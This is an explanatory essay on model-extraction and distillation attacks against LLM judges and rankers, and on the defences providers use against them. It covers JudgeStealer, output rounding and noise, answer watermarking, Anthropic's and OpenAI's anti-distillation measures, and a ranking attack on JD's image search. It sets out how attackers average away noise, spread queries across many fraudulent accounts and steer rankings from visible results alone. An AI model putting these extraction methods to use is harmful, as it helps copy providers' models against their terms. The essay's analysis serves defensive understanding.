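Services that return numbers can make them less informative. ModelGuard, a defence for classifiers, changes the probabilities that a service returns while keeping the loss of usefulness below a set limit. Sun and colleagues say it limits how much information an outsider can recover, even one who knows about the defence and adapts to it. They suggest that a language-model service could similarly round the probabilities it returns with its text, or add noise to them, without changing the text.

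Rounding mostly hides small differences. If a reward model scores two replies 3.8 and 3.9 and the service rounds to the nearest half, both become 4.0, and an outsider trying to copy the model can't tell which scored higher. Scores of 3.6 and 3.9 become 3.5 and 4.0, which keeps their order. Rounding also hides small differences from customers who use the scores to choose between two good replies.

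Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would hide such differences in a single answer, but averaging 100 independent answers reduces the noise to 0.05. A provider can prevent this by returning the same noise whenever a query is repeated. Even then, fitting a surrogate to many different replies would average out errors that are independent across replies.

If a service returns only an order, these methods have nothing left to change except the order itself.

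### Marking the answers

Providers can also mark a model's outputs so they can recognise a copy later. ModelShield instructs the hidden language model to work certain words into its replies. If a suspected copy uses those words significantly more often than expected by chance, the provider has evidence that the copy was trained on the marked replies. Sun and colleagues note that such marks help to attribute a copy but don't prevent copying, and Zhang and Chen prefer to alter the lists for the same reason.

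A judge that returns only a letter or a grade can't carry a watermark in its wording, but it could carry one in its decisions. The provider could secretly choose 20 pairs of equally good replies and fix an arbitrary winner for each. An unrelated judge would match 18 or more of these verdicts by chance about once in 5,000 times, so a suspected copy that matched that many would need an explanation.

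This would work only if the surrogate learned the arbitrary verdicts. A surrogate trained on 600 other replies probably wouldn't, unless the verdicts followed some hidden rule that also affected those replies. A rule broad enough for a surrogate to learn this way would also affect honest customers' results.

### Testing defences against a copied judge

Sun and colleagues tested JudgeStealer against defences that detect abnormal queries, alter answers to spoil them as training data, or trace ownership. They report that the attack remained effective against all three.

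The result on altered answers is plausible, since a grade from 1 to 10 leaves little room for changes that don't harm customers. If a judge's true grades for two replies are 9 and 4, shifting each by a point doesn't change which reply wins. Shifts large enough to reverse that order would make the judge useless to its customers. Small shifts matter mainly for close pairs, where the surrogate is probably least reliable anyway.

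An attack defeats an ownership-tracing mark only if the provider can no longer recognise the surrogate as a copy. A surrogate that still agrees with the judge as often as before doesn't meet that standard on agreement alone, because the mark isn't meant to lower agreement.

These tests also examine each defence separately, but a live service can combine them. No published test on a copied judge has measured how a cap of 500 queries a day, a detector and occasional changes to the model would interact.

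### What providers report from live services

In some of the more than 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026, Claude graded replies against a written rubric. JudgeStealer's 600 queries would be 0.4 percent of 150,000, but Anthropic didn't say how many of the exchanges were gradings or whether anyone used them to build a surrogate judge. DeepSeek could have trained a chatbot directly on Claude's grades without building one. Anthropic also didn't report how closely any other model's judgments matched Claude's.

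Outsiders can't check most of these accusations, and some of the accused deny them. Moonshot, which Anthropic also named in February, denied in July that its model Kimi K3 came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. That denial covers only one model and doesn't address grading. Interconnects takes a more moderate view of distillation, arguing that it helps very unevenly, with large gains for a laboratory that lacks its own training process for some ability, and that most of it is fairly benign processing and refining of existing data.

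The later disclosures involve much larger numbers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent. That is about 2,080 a minute, or 35 times the limit assumed in the table. At that rate, comparing every pair of 1,000 items would take four hours. A per-account limit is therefore a poor guide to how much a large organisation can collect.

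### Anthropic's measures of October 2026

Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that early evidence suggests distillers are harvesting around 90 to 99 percent less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes a more specific version of the claim, that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower". Reasoning tokens are the text Claude writes while working towards an answer, and Anthropic regards them as the most valuable material for training a rival.

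Anthropic's defences against distillation include account bans, usage caps, charges for blocked queries and a two-stage classifier that blocks suspected extraction, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. It also says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

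The defences also affect honest customers. The French technology site Clubic reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude produced no answer, and that the filters can block legitimate requests too. If the error rate applies to each query, a team that sends 10,000 gradings a night could lose up to ten and still pay for some of them. Several developers also had to change their software to fit new rules on conversation histories. Anthropic warns on its help pages that one temporary fix can significantly increase output tokens.

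These figures come from Anthropic's own evaluations, and Clubic notes that the company doesn't know how long the protections will withstand new techniques. The figures are also weak evidence about rankings. A classifier that stops Claude from revealing its reasoning can leave its verdicts unchanged, since customers who use Claude as a judge pay for those verdicts. Even if the reduction applied to gradings, 10 percent of 150,000 exchanges would be 25 times JudgeStealer's query budget, and 1 percent would be 2.5 times that budget.

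Protecting a judge's reasoning may still make the judge somewhat harder to copy. JudgeStealer's surrogates of GPT-5.4 agreed with that model more often when they also learned from its explanations. But a service that shows customers an explanation with each verdict also gives that text to an outsider trying to copy the judge.

### OpenAI's rules and tests

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* says that a model can learn from another model's judgments about which answers are better and why, but most of its evidence is again about hidden reasoning. In an internal test, automated attacks that tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones.

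The success rate for reasoning behind the current answer fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's November 2026 report on the post, *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI also said that it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. In another internal study, models trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries of it. No comparable figure measures how much a model learns from OpenAI's rankings or how closely it reproduces them.

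From 20 November 2026, OpenAI's usage policy prohibits supplying labels, scores, rankings or corrections to train an alternative model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). It also prohibits selecting or filtering training data for that purpose. A developer could therefore break the rules without building a surrogate judge, for example by using OpenAI's model to choose the best training examples for a competing chatbot. Such a rule gives the provider grounds to close an account, but it doesn't reduce what each answer reveals.

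Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate in April 2026 that all these providers face a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping their products easy to use. Defences at one company may also send distillers to another. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI. The report relies largely on anonymous sources, and nobody has published server logs or training data that would confirm it.

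### Changing the order on a live shop

In 2021 Mo Zhou and colleagues also tested a ranking attack on a live service, the image search of the large Chinese online shop JD, where a customer submits a photograph and gets back a list of similar products. They wanted to change the photograph slightly so that chosen products would appear in an order they had picked in advance.

Zhou and colleagues couldn't see the scores, so they measured progress from the returned list alone. Their measure resembles Kendall's tau, but it also falls with each pair of chosen products missing from the visible results. They then made small changes to the photograph and used this measure to choose which direction to search in. They reported that the attack worked on the live service as well as in their laboratory tests.

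The attack didn't need a surrogate, and the experiment gives no estimate of how closely anyone could copy JD's ranker. The altered photograph changes the results only for someone who searches with it. The experiment still shows that hiding the scores and shortening the list aren't enough to stop an outsider from steering a live ranking for one input.
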